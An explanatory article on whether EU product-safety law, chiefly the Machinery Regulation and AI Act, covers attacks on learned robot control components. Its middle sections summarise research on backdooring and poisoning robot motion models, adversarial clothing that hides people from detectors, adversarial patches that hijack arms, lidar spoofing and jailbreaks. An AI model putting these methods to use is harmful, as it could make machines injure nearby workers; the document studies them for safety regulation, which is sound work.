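# Cybersecurity of AI-enabled machinery: does product-safety law cover software attacks on learned control systems?

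## Machines, learned components and the rules that make a product safe to sell

AI-enabled machinery has control software that includes a model trained on data, such as a neural network that a robot uses to recognise people. Such a model is called a learned component because its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by a programmer. An attacker who alters the model or feeds it misleading input can make a machine move when it should stand still, so a breach of computer security can cause injury.

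Product-safety law, the rules a manufacturer must satisfy before selling a machine, developed around accidents, such as those caused by broken parts, worn brakes or operators reaching past a guard. How far it also requires manufacturers to protect machines against deliberate attack is a newer question. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, is one law that addresses this explicitly. It replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by the EU's workplace-safety agency, EU-OSHA.

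### Control systems and safety functions

In a powered machine, sensors and operators' controls send signals to a controller, which works out a response for motors, valves or brakes to carry out. This loop often repeats many times a second. *Safety of machinery* (2018), a technical report by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) on cyber-attacks and machine safety, uses the term "machine control system" for the whole arrangement, whether it works by electronics, hydraulics, compressed air or mechanical linkages.

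Some functions of that system exist to prevent injury. For example, a light curtain stops a press when a hand breaks the beam, and an interlock cuts the power when someone opens a gate. The European Union defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure to eliminate or reduce a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. Such a failure is easy to miss because a press with a broken light curtain keeps stamping parts normally, and the fault only becomes apparent when someone reaches in.

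In its guide to the 2006 Directive, the European Commission therefore describes several ways to build a control system so that one fault does not remove the protection. Designers can choose especially reliable parts, or have the controller test the safety function at intervals. They can also duplicate the critical parts, preferably with different technology in each channel so that a single cause does not disable both, or add automatic monitoring that detects a fault and stops the machine.

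How much of this a function needs depends on the risk behind it, and two standards named in the guide provide the scales. EN ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions in five performance levels, from a (the lowest) to e. EN 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 3. The designer derives the required level from how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could avoid it. Both scales rest largely on the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. This must be below one in a million for performance level d and the corresponding SIL 2, and below one in ten million for level e and SIL 3. (A million hours is about 114 years.) To reach a given level, a function must also meet conditions on its architecture, fault detection and software development, because a programming error is present in every copy from the start rather than occurring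 at random.

### A robot arm beside people

A robot arm might pack spare parts at a bench where people also work, with no fence between them. A camera watches the bench, and a learned component finds people in the images and estimates how near they are. The arm slows down when a person comes within a set distance and stops when they come within a shorter one. Both distances have to allow for the system's reaction time, since a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in half a second.

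A second learned component plans the arm's motion. It is what Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, call a vision-language-action model. The model takes in camera images and a written or spoken instruction, such as "put the small boxes on the left". It treats both as sequences of small units of data and predicts the next units, much as a chatbot predicts the next words, but its output is movement. The manufacturer trained both models before sale and sends new versions over a remote connection.

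The camera model performs a safety function. The motion model only directs the work. It may plan a clumsy path or misread an instruction, but nobody gets hurt as long as the camera model stops the arm in time. The motion model still falls under safety law. The European Commission's guide applies the Directive's control-system requirements to every part whose fault can lead to hazardous unexpected behaviour, and treats the parts that perform safety functions as particularly important.

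The separation also depends on the design. If the motion model's software can delay the stop command, or if one update package replaces both models, an attack on the working side reaches the protective side. If the manufacturer merged the two models into one that plans paths around people, that model would perform a safety function.

According to the recitals of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, outside assessment of safety software is compulsory only for machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions. Whether a model fixed before sale counts as self-evolving is disputed.

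The reliability scales don't fit either model well. A camera model can overlook a person even when no part has broken, because the light is poor or few of the training images showed people crouching. The European Commission's *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives the example of fruit-picking robots. Their algorithms already classified with a success rate above 90%, but a shortcoming in the data could still lead a robot to injure an animal or a person.

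An accuracy of ninety per cent and a rate of one failure in a million hours measure different things. A system that looks at the bench thirty times a second gets many chances to correct a miss, but its misses are not independent, since whatever hid the person in one image will probably hide them in the next. Converting an accuracy score into an hourly failure rate therefore requires much more evidence.

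### From essential requirements to the CE marking

The EU regulates machines by the same method it uses for lifts, radio equipment and many other products. The Commission explains this method in a general handbook, the Blue Guide, which it revised in June 2022, according to KAN's German notice *Blue Guide updated*.

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation contains the essential health and safety requirements. The European Union allows a machine onto the market only if it meets them when properly installed and maintained, and used as intended or under reasonably foreseeable conditions. The requirements specify results and mostly leave the means to the manufacturer. Under the 2006 Directive, for example, a fault in the control system's software must not lead to a hazardous situation.

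The manufacturer then assesses the machine's risks, works out which requirements apply and chooses measures to meet them. For the robot arm, this means listing how it could crush, strike or trap someone, at the bench and during cleaning and repair. The recitals extend the assessment to three things that matter for an arm with two models and a remote connection: software updates the manufacturer foresees at the time of sale, intended evolution of the machine's behaviour at varying levels of autonomy, and interactions between components.

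Harmonised standards turn the objectives into technical detail. The Commission asks European standards organisations to draft them. Once it publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities take it to meet the requirements the standard covers, but no others. Manufacturers don't have to use a standard, but demonstrating in the technical file that another solution meets the requirements is usually more work. If the standards organisations refuse the request, miss the deadline or deliver a standard that does not comply with the request, the Commission may issue common specifications with the same effect.

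Next comes conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the machine meets the requirements. For most machinery the manufacturer carries it out alone. Annex I lists the exceptions in two parts:

| Category of machine | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Not listed in Annex I | The manufacturer |
| Annex I, Part B | The manufacturer, if it has followed harmonised standards or common specifications for that category covering all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body takes part |
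| Annex I, Part A | A notified body always takes part |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a state has designated to assess products. It may examine a representative design, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system or check a single finished machine.

The manufacturer then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the product's compliance, and affixes the CE marking. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement, though buyers often take it for an official approval. For most machines, no outside body has examined the design.

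National authorities check machines later, through market surveillance. They can demand the technical documentation for at least ten years after sale, and can ask for the source code or programming logic in it if they need it to verify compliance. They may learn little from the code of a learned component, because most of its behaviour depends on numerical weights that no one can read as a program. A manufacturer with reason to believe that a machine does not conform must correct, withdraw or recall it, and must inform the authorities at once if it presents a risk.

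### Why an attacker fits badly into this method

The method relies on patterns in accidents. Engineers can count how often relays fail, and they know that operators in a hurry will reach around a guard. The European Commission said that producers determine foreseeable uses and misuses from past use of the same type of product, accident investigations and human behaviour. An attacker studies the same machine to find a case that this experience doesn't cover.

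The difference between a random fault and an attack is clearest in their timing. Suppose a random fault makes the arm swing out of its path once in a million hours, and someone stands within reach for one hour in twenty. If the two events are independent, the arm swings while someone is within reach about once in twenty million hours. An attacker who plants behaviour triggered by a person's presence removes the factor of twenty. The one-in-a-million figure no longer applies either, because it came from the failure rates of parts, and no part has failed.

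Attacks weaken redundancy in a similar way. If two independent channels each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance that both fail together is one in a million. But a single tampered update that reaches both channels can make them fail together, and it may reach every arm of that model in the same week. Using different technology in each channel makes an attack harder, though a patient attacker can work on one channel and then the other.

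Automatic monitoring looks for signs of breakdown, such as a missing signal or two sensors that disagree. A deceived camera model shows no such signs, because it still sends a well-formed message that wrongly reports the bench as empty.

ISO recognised much of this in a 2018 technical report. The report describes machine safety as a "rather static field" in which the manufacturer does most of the work before first use. It contrasts this with security, where threats keep changing and the manufacturer, integrator, user and service provider must all act throughout the machine's life. The report recommends assessing safety first, then checking the resulting protective measures for weaknesses an attacker could exploit. It expresses the likelihood of an attack only in words, rating the safety relevance of a deliberate attempt to endanger the machine or people near it as "unlikely but possible",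 and gives no frequency that a designer could compare with a performance level.

One part of ISO's reasoning does not apply to learned components. ISO defines an attack as an attempt to gain unauthorised access, and concludes that a machine with no direct or indirect interface to outside IT systems can count as not vulnerable. But an attacker can place a misleading pattern in front of a camera without gaining any access. Attacks can reach a learned component by four routes: what the sensors perceive, a connection to the machine, the supply of data or models, and the instructions people give it.

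Some older safety measures work as well against attacks as they do against faults. A mechanical speed limit, or an emergency stop wired directly to the power supply, works whatever caused the dangerous movement. ISO therefore recommends that machines with remote maintenance have protective measures that do not depend on software and cannot be bypassed remotely.

### How the question reached the legislators

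The 2006 Directive did not expressly address malicious attacks, and experts disagreed on whether it covered them. ISO argued that it did not, because sabotage is a crime and so lies "outside the scope of current safety legislation", and because a cyber-attack is not reasonably foreseeable misuse. It still advised manufacturers, as good practice, to consider attacks that could affect safety. But the Directive's obligations also covered "foreseeable abnormal situations", and by 2018 an attack on a networked factory was foreseeable.

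In its report of 19 February 2020, the European Commission took a broader view, writing that product safety covers all kinds of risks arising from a product, including cyber risks. Its examples were a car radio whose security gaps could let outsiders into the vehicle's control systems, and an attack on an industrial plant's critical controls intended to cause an explosion. But the Commission acknowledged that EU product-safety law did not generally contain specific mandatory requirements against cyber-threats that affect users' safety, apart from security provisions in areas such as medical devices, radio equipment and vehicles. Without specific requirements, manufacturers have little to design to and authorities have little to enforce. The Commission also noted that the law did not explicitly address the dangers of faulty data. It suggested that manufacturers might need to build in features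 that prevent the upload of software affecting safety, and it named the Machinery Directive among the laws with gaps to close.

The European Commission was already revising the Directive. It finished an evaluation in May 2018 and proposed a replacement in April 2021, according to the *Machinery Directive* entry on its scoreboard of legislative reviews. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021), which accompanied the proposal, repeats the 2020 finding about gaps.

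According to recital 12 of the Regulation that the European Union adopted on 14 June 2023, the new law should cover safety risks from new digital technologies. Recital 25 calls for proportionate measures against "malicious third parties", limited to protecting the safety of the product. Recital 69 reflects an older approach, under which a machine fails the requirements only in conditions "which could result from lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Attacks are unlawful and good ones are hard to predict, so a manufacturer could cite recital 69 against the duty that recital 25 calls for. Recitals create no obligations themselves, so the answer has to come from the binding requirements in Annex III on "corruption", the Regulation's word for accidental or intentional interference with a machine's hardware, software or data.

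## How attackers can reach a learned component, and what experiments have shown

Replacing the file that holds the camera model's weights is clearly what the Machinery Regulation calls corruption. Other attacks leave every file and wire unchanged, yet the arm may still fail to stop. Applying the legal wording therefore requires knowing what an attacker tampers with, which differs greatly between the four routes.

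The usual protection against tampering is an integrity check. The manufacturer computes a short fingerprint of each software file and signs it with a secret key. The machine recomputes the fingerprint when it starts or receives an update, and rejects any file that doesn't match. This works for a neural network's weights as well as for ordinary code, since both are files. But the check only confirms that the file is the one the manufacturer signed, and doesn't test how the model behaves.

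| Route | Access the attacker needs | What changes inside the machine | Would an integrity check notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A connection to the machine | Its network, radio link, maintenance port or update server | Software, weights, settings, or data passing between parts | Altered files: yes, unless the attacker holds the signing key or controls the check. Altered data in transit: no |
| The supply of data or models | Training recordings, a ready-made model or the training process | Nothing after delivery, because the hidden behaviour arrives with the model | No, because the manufacturer signs the tampered model |
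| What the sensors perceive | A place in the sensor's view, or a line of sight to it | Nothing | No |
| Instructions | A way to speak, type or show text to the machine | Nothing lasting | No |

### Through a connection to the machine

An attacker who took over the robot arm's update connection, or the server behind it, could send a camera model that classifies every image as an empty bench. A working integrity check would reject the file unless the attacker had also stolen the signing key. But if integrators are allowed to adjust the distance at which the arm stops, the check may not cover that setting, and an attacker could shorten the distance without changing the model.

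Evidence that outsiders can get into robots comes from products on sale, many made by Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer of four-legged and humanoid robots. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) describes how the owner's phone app connects to Unitree's four-legged Go2 over Bluetooth and gives it the Wi-Fi details. A fixed encryption key written into the software protects that exchange, so someone who extracts the key once can try it on other robots.

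Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined Unitree's G1 humanoid and partly reverse-engineered its encryption. They found that the robot sent sensor and status data to remote servers every 300 seconds without notifying the operator. They also called its security architecture the most mature they had observed in commercial robotics. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), based on a physical teardown of a G1 and an analysis of its files and network traffic, adds that an attacker could use the robot to compromise other systems.

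Security varies widely between manufacturers. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of six major platforms, describes Boston Dynamics' Spot as the security benchmark and Unitree's robots as having serious flaws that affect whole fleets. It also reports that in October 2025 INCIBE-CERT, a Spanish cybersecurity response team, disclosed several significant vulnerabilities in a robot that military forces use for perimeter security. According to the survey, the field has moved since 2023 from academic research towards active exploitation of robots in use.

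These findings concern access and leaked data, and don't include a test in which someone tampered with a person-detecting model and a machine then failed to stop. An intruder with full control of a robot's computer would hardly need to tamper with the model, since they could send commands to the motors directly. But tampering with the model is harder to notice, because a slightly wrong model looks much like one that is just not very good.

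An intruder can also alter the images on their way to the model, without changing the model. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, tried this on two motion models across nine tabletop tasks, with 20 test sequences for each task. Their method uses the model's weights to calculate small changes to the camera images that push the predicted movement in a chosen direction. A little over half of the attacks succeeded, meaning that they made the robot break a limit on distance from people, speed or contact. The researchers derived these limits from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work beside humans.

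Huang and colleagues then gave a UR3, a small commercial robot arm, a knife and the task of cutting an apple. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm turned the knife towards a nearby person and approached them. This is the most direct evidence of danger to a person in these experiments, though the set-up favoured the attacker. The researchers had the model's weights, computed the attack on recorded footage and replayed the result on the arm, so the arm was not responding to live images. When they prepared the attack on a substitute model, the success rate against one of the two models fell from 0.5 to 0.1. A live attack would also need continuing access to the camera's data stream. An integrity check on stored files would not detect it, but authenticating the camera's messages might.

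#### The Triton attack of 2017

In 2017 attackers entered the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached its safety controllers, the computers that shut the process down when conditions such as pressure leave the safe range. Through an engineering workstation they loaded malware, later called Triton, that could rewrite the controllers' logic. The controllers had redundant processors, and when a check between them failed, they shut the plant down. Engineers investigating the shutdown found the malware. In 2022 the US Justice Department unsealed charges against an employee of a Russian state research institute over the attack.

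The attack injured nobody, and the controllers contained no learned component. It is relevant because the attackers spent considerable effort on a system whose failure matters only when something else goes wrong, which is also true of the arm's camera model. A mechanism for detecting faults exposed the attackers by chance. Comparing two copies of the same tampered neural network would not have revealed the tampering, because their outputs would have matched.

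### Through the supply of data or models

An attacker who tampers with training may never go near the machine. Developers train motion models on demonstrations, which are recordings of an arm performing a task, often under a person's remote control. They commonly start from a ready-made model and adjust it with recordings from the place where the robot will work. Harmful data or changes to the model could come from a contractor who makes the recordings, a public dataset or a company that sells training as a service.

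Data poisoning means tampering with the training data, usually to create a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears, then does something else. For the packing arm, the trigger might be an object on the bench or, if the attacker targeted the camera model, a particular item of clothing. Acceptance tests would miss the backdoor because the testers wouldn't know the trigger.

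Research on attacking motion models has moved quickly from making robots fail to making them perform specific actions. *BadVLA* (2025) presented the first untargeted backdoor for vision-language-action models. It assumes that the attacker runs the training service, and a visible trigger then makes the robot behave incorrectly. *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark that compares such attacks, describes another backdoor that opens the gripper whenever its trigger appears. This would be serious if the robot were holding a heavy part above someone's hand, though only a minor nuisance if it were holding a small cardboard box. The benchmark also introduced its own attack, which aims to make the robot carry out a long sequence of movements chosen by the attacker.

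In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested what an outsider could do by altering only the recordings, without knowing which model the victim would train. They used an SO-101, a cheap 3D-printed laboratory arm, on five tasks such as opening a drawer and inserting a peg. They poisoned 10% of the 100 recordings for each task. The trigger was a slightly unusual starting position of the arm's joints rather than an object, and the poisoned recordings paired this position with the normal movements in reverse.

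Over 100 trials for each task, the trigger made the five models fail between 89.5% and 98.3% of the time. Without the trigger, the poisoned models did nearly as well as clean ones. In the same comparison, the *BadVLA* method caused failure between 54% and 76% of the time, probably because a visible trigger looks different as lighting and camera angle change.

Guo and colleagues needed somebody to put the arm into the trigger position, and they suggest that a maintenance technician could do this. That is plausible in a factory, but a technician with bad intentions has simpler ways to cause harm. The technique seems more worrying where a machine could reach the position by itself while working, but they did not test that case.

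Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, tried to cause a specific action with far less poisoned data. They used an AgileX PiPER laboratory arm and four tasks, such as placing a bowl on a plate, and trained the model on 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations for each task. The trigger was an extra blue cup on the table, which was meant to make the arm ignore its instruction and put the cup on a white plate.

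It did so in 46 of 80 trials and failed to complete its instructed task in 72, compared with 32 failures in 80 trials when the cup was absent. A buyer would otherwise find it hard to tell the tampered model from a clean one, because the tampered model completed 48 of 80 ordinary trials and the clean model completed 50.

The attack was harder than the use of only two poisoned demonstrations suggests, because the attacker also knew the model and controlled its training, with separate sets of adjustments for clean and poisoned recordings. In simulation, the full method redirected the arm in 86.4% of trials on one set of tasks. The rate was 68.8% with a more ordinary training process and 20.4% with a trigger object whose appearance the attacker had not optimised. Optimising the trigger therefore mattered more than controlling the training, and it required access to the model. Further training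 on clean data removed only part of the effect.

An integrity check does not prevent an attack by this route, because the manufacturer would sign the backdoored model in good faith. The signature would only protect the model against later alteration. Knowing where the data and the base model came from could help, but that is harder to establish than whether a file has changed.

The models attacked in these experiments all direct the work. None of the experiments involved a backdoor in a person detector that controls when a machine stops. On the packing arm, the camera model could still stop the arm if an attacker hijacked the motion model, unless the attacker had poisoned both models through the same supplier.

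### Through what the sensors perceive

An attacker can target a camera-based component just by putting something in the camera's view. Research systems already use cameras to protect people from robot arms. *A Virtual Fencing Framework for Safe and Efficient Collaborative Robotics* (2025) uses person detection from an ordinary colour camera in place of a physical barrier around a robot. If a pattern on someone's jacket prevents the system from detecting them, the arm continues at full speed.

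Designers of such patterns start with a detector and calculate which changes to the pattern lower the score the detector gives to a person. They repeat this over many simulated views, distances and lighting conditions so that the pattern still works when it is printed and moving. The calculation is much easier with access to the target detector's weights. Researchers call an attack with this access a white-box attack and one without it a black-box attack.

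#### Clothing that hides a person

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, made a shirt and trousers from fabric printed with an adversarial pattern. Two people wore the clothes and turned in circles in front of a camera. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, missed the wearers in about 96% of the images. Nine versions of the detector with added defences each missed them in at least 64.84% of images. The team had designed the pattern using the undefended detector and two of the defended versions.

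Newer detectors have the same weakness. In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) made clothing that resembles ordinary camouflage and tested it on several generations of YOLO, a popular family of fast detectors. In digital tests, a pattern they designed against YOLOv8 also hid people from YOLO26, a 2026 model, in 63.2% of cases, and from another detector, FCOS, in 97.2%. In physical tests, the clothing evaded detection more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

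In the digital tests, the *AdvTiles* pattern worked best at close range, where a robot arm most needs to stop. It succeeded 95.9% of the time at 3 metres and 60.8% at 9 metres.

These rates are per image, however. At thirty images a second, a detector that misses a person in 96% of images still detects them slightly more than once a second on average, so an arm that stops on any single detection might stop in time. But detections probably cluster at certain angles (the defended detectors did best with the wearer side-on), and a person walking straight towards the arm may present none of those angles. Many designers also require several detections in a row to avoid needless stops. Neither team connected its detector to a machine, so neither measured how often an arm would fail to stop.

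#### Thermal cameras and lidar

Attackers can also design for systems that add a different kind of sensor as a defence. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes clothing that changes how the wearer appears to both an ordinary and a thermal camera. Volunteers wore it in groups of two to four in 116 videos, which provided 5,220 pairs of images. The clothing evaded several detectors that combine the two kinds of image in different ways. As with the other clothing, the experiment tested detectors and not machines.

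Lidar measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses, and an attacker with a laser can send false returns. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) used this against ground vehicles that locate themselves by comparing lidar measurements with a map. In real-world experiments, the attack shifted the calculated position by more than 4.2 metres with each of three common algorithms. An error of that size could put a mobile warehouse robot in a walkway. The experiments concerned the vehicle's estimate of its own position, so the result does not apply directly to a scanner that detects people near a fixed arm.

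#### Patches that disrupt the motion model

A printed pattern can also disrupt the model that plans movement. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) put an 18-centimetre square patch in the workspace of a ROKAE laboratory arm controlled by OpenVLA, an openly available motion model. They ran each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it. With the patch, the success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on the other.

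The attacker in this experiment could use information from inside the model but saw only the start of a movement before designing the patch. In simulation, designing the patch took about 50 seconds on one high-end processor. An attacker could plausibly watch a robot arm begin a job and have a patch ready to print soon afterwards.

Some patches have a more precise effect. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports a test on a Franka laboratory arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. When the printed patch came into view, the arm moved to a position the attacker had chosen and stayed there. It resumed its task when the patch was removed and was diverted again when the patch returned. In tests on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, every attempt failed when the attacker knew the model. When the attacker did not, 79.3% failed in the setting that modelled a physical patch. In comparison,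 39.5% failed with a harmless patch and 23.5% with no patch, so the attack accounts for only part of the 79.3%.

An attacker without access to a robot's model may still be able to disrupt it. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, designed a visual patch using one robot model and tested it in simulation on others. One of them, LaWAM, completed 99% of its tasks normally, about 92% with a random pattern in view and about 37% with the designed patch. The attacker could also choose which object the robot would mishandle by placing the same patch beneath that object.

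Evidence from real robots is more limited. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) also attacked a physical robot without access to its model. The robot failed in every tested run, but only three trials tested different patch positions. According to the paper, physical robots are somewhat harder to disturb than simulated ones because path smoothing and mechanical slack absorb some of the bad decisions.

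None of this changes the machine's software, so an integrity check would pass before, during and after the attack. The patch or jacket remains as physical evidence, but investigators could overlook it.

### Through instructions

The arm's motion model accepts written or spoken instructions, which give an attacker another way to reach it. Developers typically train such models to refuse dangerous commands, and a jailbreak is wording that gets around the refusal. The attacker needs no more technical access than any operator has, and may not need even that if the model acts on text it reads in the scene, such as a label on a box.

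Perlo and colleagues point to research showing that commercially available robots inherit the jailbreak weaknesses of the language models inside them. The harmful tasks they list include deliberately colliding with people. They also warn that vision-language-action models create further opportunities for attack, because an attacker can combine a visual scene with an instruction in ways that defences designed for only text or only images don't anticipate. They give no success rates, so their account establishes that the problem exists in products but not how reliably an attack would work on an industrial arm.

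A jailbreak matters only where people's safety depends on a model refusing unsafe instructions. The packing arm's safety shouldn't depend on this, because the camera model should stop the arm when someone is at the bench, whatever instruction the motion model has accepted. The camera model takes no instructions, so an attacker can't use wording to make it classify the bench as empty. If the manufacturer merges the two models, that protection disappears, because the same model would both take the operator's instructions and detect people.

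Integrity checks don't apply here, because the attacker has sent an ordinary command through the usual channel. A log of instructions would show what happened, but only afterwards.

### From a failed task to an injured person

Most of these experiments count failed tasks, and a failed task is often harmless. If a patch makes an arm freeze, that is usually what a safety engineer wants, unless the arm is pressing on someone's hand. Huang and colleagues criticise earlier work for treating every malfunction as a safety problem. Their knife experiment is the only robot trial described here that measured movement towards a person, but its ten trials on replayed footage are a small basis for estimating risk.

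The experiments also tested the models rather than complete safety systems, so they don't measure whether an independent scanner, a fixed speed limit or a force limit would have prevented harm. A manufacturer can't conclude from Wang and colleagues' printed patch either that a properly guarded arm is dangerous or that its own safeguards would hold. None of these studies attacked a camera model that controls the stop of a machine on sale with the machine's other protections switched on, which would be the most informative test for the packing arm.

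Many of the best results depended on access to the model, and the knife attack lost most of its effect without it. How reassuring this is remains debatable, because manufacturers can build on open models such as OpenVLA, which attackers can also download. The clothing and patch experiments also show that some patterns work well enough to be useful on models the attacker has not had access to. Keeping a model secret probably makes an attack harder, but it seems a poor basis for a safety case.

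None of the studies reports an injury caused by an attack on a learned component. Perlo and colleagues cite reports of more industrial injuries after companies introduced AI-controlled robots, but class these as accidents. The lack of documented attacks is only mildly reassuring, because machines that rely on learned components to protect people are still fairly new. An attack through the sensors could also be hard to recognise afterwards. Investigators would find unaltered software and a camera model that had failed to detect someone, as they would after an ordinary detection failure.

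## Deciding which European rules apply to a machine, and from what date

How closely the EU examines a learned component depends on three questions, which a manufacturer can take in order:

1. Is the product machinery, a safety component sold on its own, or something the law excludes?
2. Does the learned component perform a safety function?
3. Does it have "self-evolving behaviour"?

Excluded products fall under other laws. If a component performs no safety function, the general requirements for control systems still apply to it, but usually nobody outside the company examines it before sale. If the answer to both of the last two questions is yes, a notified body becomes involved. The packing arm's camera model does not change after the manufacturer trains it, and there is no authoritative answer yet to the third question for models of that kind.

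### Is the product machinery?

Under the Regulation, machinery usually means an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system and a specific application. The packing arm meets this definition, and so does an arm that lacks only the upload of its software. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the Regulation by delivering the two models later.

A bare robot arm sold for someone else to build into a packing station usually counts as partly completed machinery, because it can't yet perform a specific application. Its maker has to meet only the relevant essential requirements, and the company that finishes and sells the station is the manufacturer of the whole machine. A factory that builds a robot for its own use is also a manufacturer.

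The exclusions cover cars and other road vehicles with their own approval rules, tractors, ships, trains, weapons, and machines built specially for military or police use. Aviation products are excluded only to the extent that aviation law covers the same requirements. Machinery mounted on a lorry or train is not excluded, so the rules apply to a lorry-mounted crane with a learned controller even if they don't apply to the lorry.

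Household appliances for domestic use mostly fall under the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. The Regulation therefore doesn't cover a robot vacuum cleaner for the home, though it does cover a motorised bed. The exclusion for research equipment applies only to machines specially designed for research and for temporary use in a laboratory, so a standard industrial arm isn't exempt just because a university has bought it.

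Where a more specific EU law covers some of a machine's risks, it replaces the Regulation only for those risks. Recital 25 also allows for separate cybersecurity laws. A connected robot arm must therefore also comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements.

### Two definitions of a safety component

The camera model performs a safety function, but the motion model doesn't. That distinction is enough to apply the Machinery Regulation's list of products that need outside assessment. But EU law also uses the term "safety component", which has two definitions.

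The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, each define "safety component". The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which can include AI systems that are safety components of products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act's definition in July 2026 because legislators thought the old wording could make too many systems high-risk.

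| | Machinery Regulation | AI Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Basic test | The component's purpose is a safety function, and its failure endangers people | Its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or its failure endangers them |
| Must it be sold on its own? | Yes | No |
| Can the machine run without it? | Yes, or with an ordinary part in its place | Irrelevant |
| Camera model built into the arm | Not a safety component, but an embedded system that ensures a safety function | Safety component |
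| Camera model sold separately | Safety component | Safety component |
| Motion model | Not a safety component | Safety component if its failure would endanger someone |

The difference that matters most for the motion model is that the AI Act joins its two conditions with "or" instead of "and". A component with no protective purpose can therefore still qualify as a safety component if its malfunction would cause harm.

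The purpose half of the test leaves the manufacturer considerable control. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which predate the amendment, take the purpose from the instructions, technical documentation and sales material. The amended Act also excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation or convenience, and a manufacturer could describe almost any motion model that way. However, the next paragraph of the Act brings back every system whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever the manufacturer calls it.

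The European Commission illustrates the failure test with AI that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance. The system is meant to save energy, but it is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. The Commission counts false negatives, late responses and misclassification that leads to a hazardous control decision among failures, including when they result from outside influences such as an unexpected data format. Its examples of causes don't include a deliberate attack, but a camera model that misses a person because of the pattern printed on their jacket has still produced a false negative.

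### Where the motion model escapes

According to the European Parliament, Part A of Annex I to the Machinery Regulation lists six categories of product, which a notified body must always assess. Four are mechanical, including vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated tools. The other two, items 5 and 6, concern machine learning. Item 5 covers safety components sold on their own, and item 6 covers machines with an embedded system that performs the same function. Both apply only if the system ensures a safety function, so they exclude the motion model, even if it keeps learning during use.

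The motion model can be a safety component under the AI Act, but that alone doesn't make it high-risk. The European Commission explains that the product must also require third-party conformity assessment. If the manufacturer replaces the camera model with a fence or a conventional laser scanner, and the motion model is the only learned component left, no notified body has to assess the arm unless it belongs to another listed category. Without that requirement, the motion model isn't high-risk, even if a malfunction could drive the arm into somebody.

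If the arm keeps its camera model and that model falls under item 6, the arm requires third-party assessment, but "in respect only of those systems" that ensure safety functions. The wording supports arguing either that this satisfies the AI Act's condition for the whole product, including the motion model, or that it does so only for the camera model.

In the robot experiments, researchers most often hijacked a component that EU law examines less strictly than the part that stops the arm. Focusing scrutiny on the stopping part makes engineering sense, but only for hazards that the protective function covers. An arm that stops only when a person comes within a metre can still throw a part at someone three metres away. Stopping the arm also does little once a backdoor has made it drop a heavy part.

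The motion model is still subject to the essential requirements, including the one on corruption. One requirement for control systems explicitly covers self-evolving behaviour or logic, whether or not the system performs a safety function. The manufacturer therefore has to address the motion model in the risk assessment. To justify the lighter treatment, the manufacturer should be able to show that no command from the model can bypass the protective functions.

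### What counts as self-evolving?

Items 5 and 6 apply to systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The Regulation does not define this phrase. A system that adjusts its own weights while the arm is working clearly qualifies. The camera model doesn't do that, because its training stopped before sale.

On the narrow reading, the two items don't cover such a model. "Self-evolving" naturally describes something that changes by itself, and a fixed file of weights doesn't. Recital 55 excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving", which fairly describes a model whose training has ended. The word "partially" is not redundant on this reading, because it covers systems in which only one part keeps learning, such as a detector that adapts to the lighting at each site.

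The broad reading starts from recital 54, which says the European Union put these systems in Annex I because of their "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity". A fixed network, like a learning one, depends on data and is opaque, and it is also connected if it receives remote updates. In an article for manufacturers, the testing company Intertek (2025) argues that the Regulation's stricter rules depend on a system's capability, not on when it learned, and so would generally cover pre-trained networks and reinforcement-learning systems frozen after training. This shows that the broad reading has serious supporters, but the article carries little authority because it cites unnamed "expert interpretations" and Intertek sells assurance services for AI.

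Recital 55 doesn't clearly settle whether the camera model is excluded. The software it excludes is both incapable of learning and "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A fixed network arguably meets the first condition but doesn't comfortably meet the second, since nobody programmed the behaviour that matters. The camera model is somewhere between the learning system and the conventional code that the recital describes.

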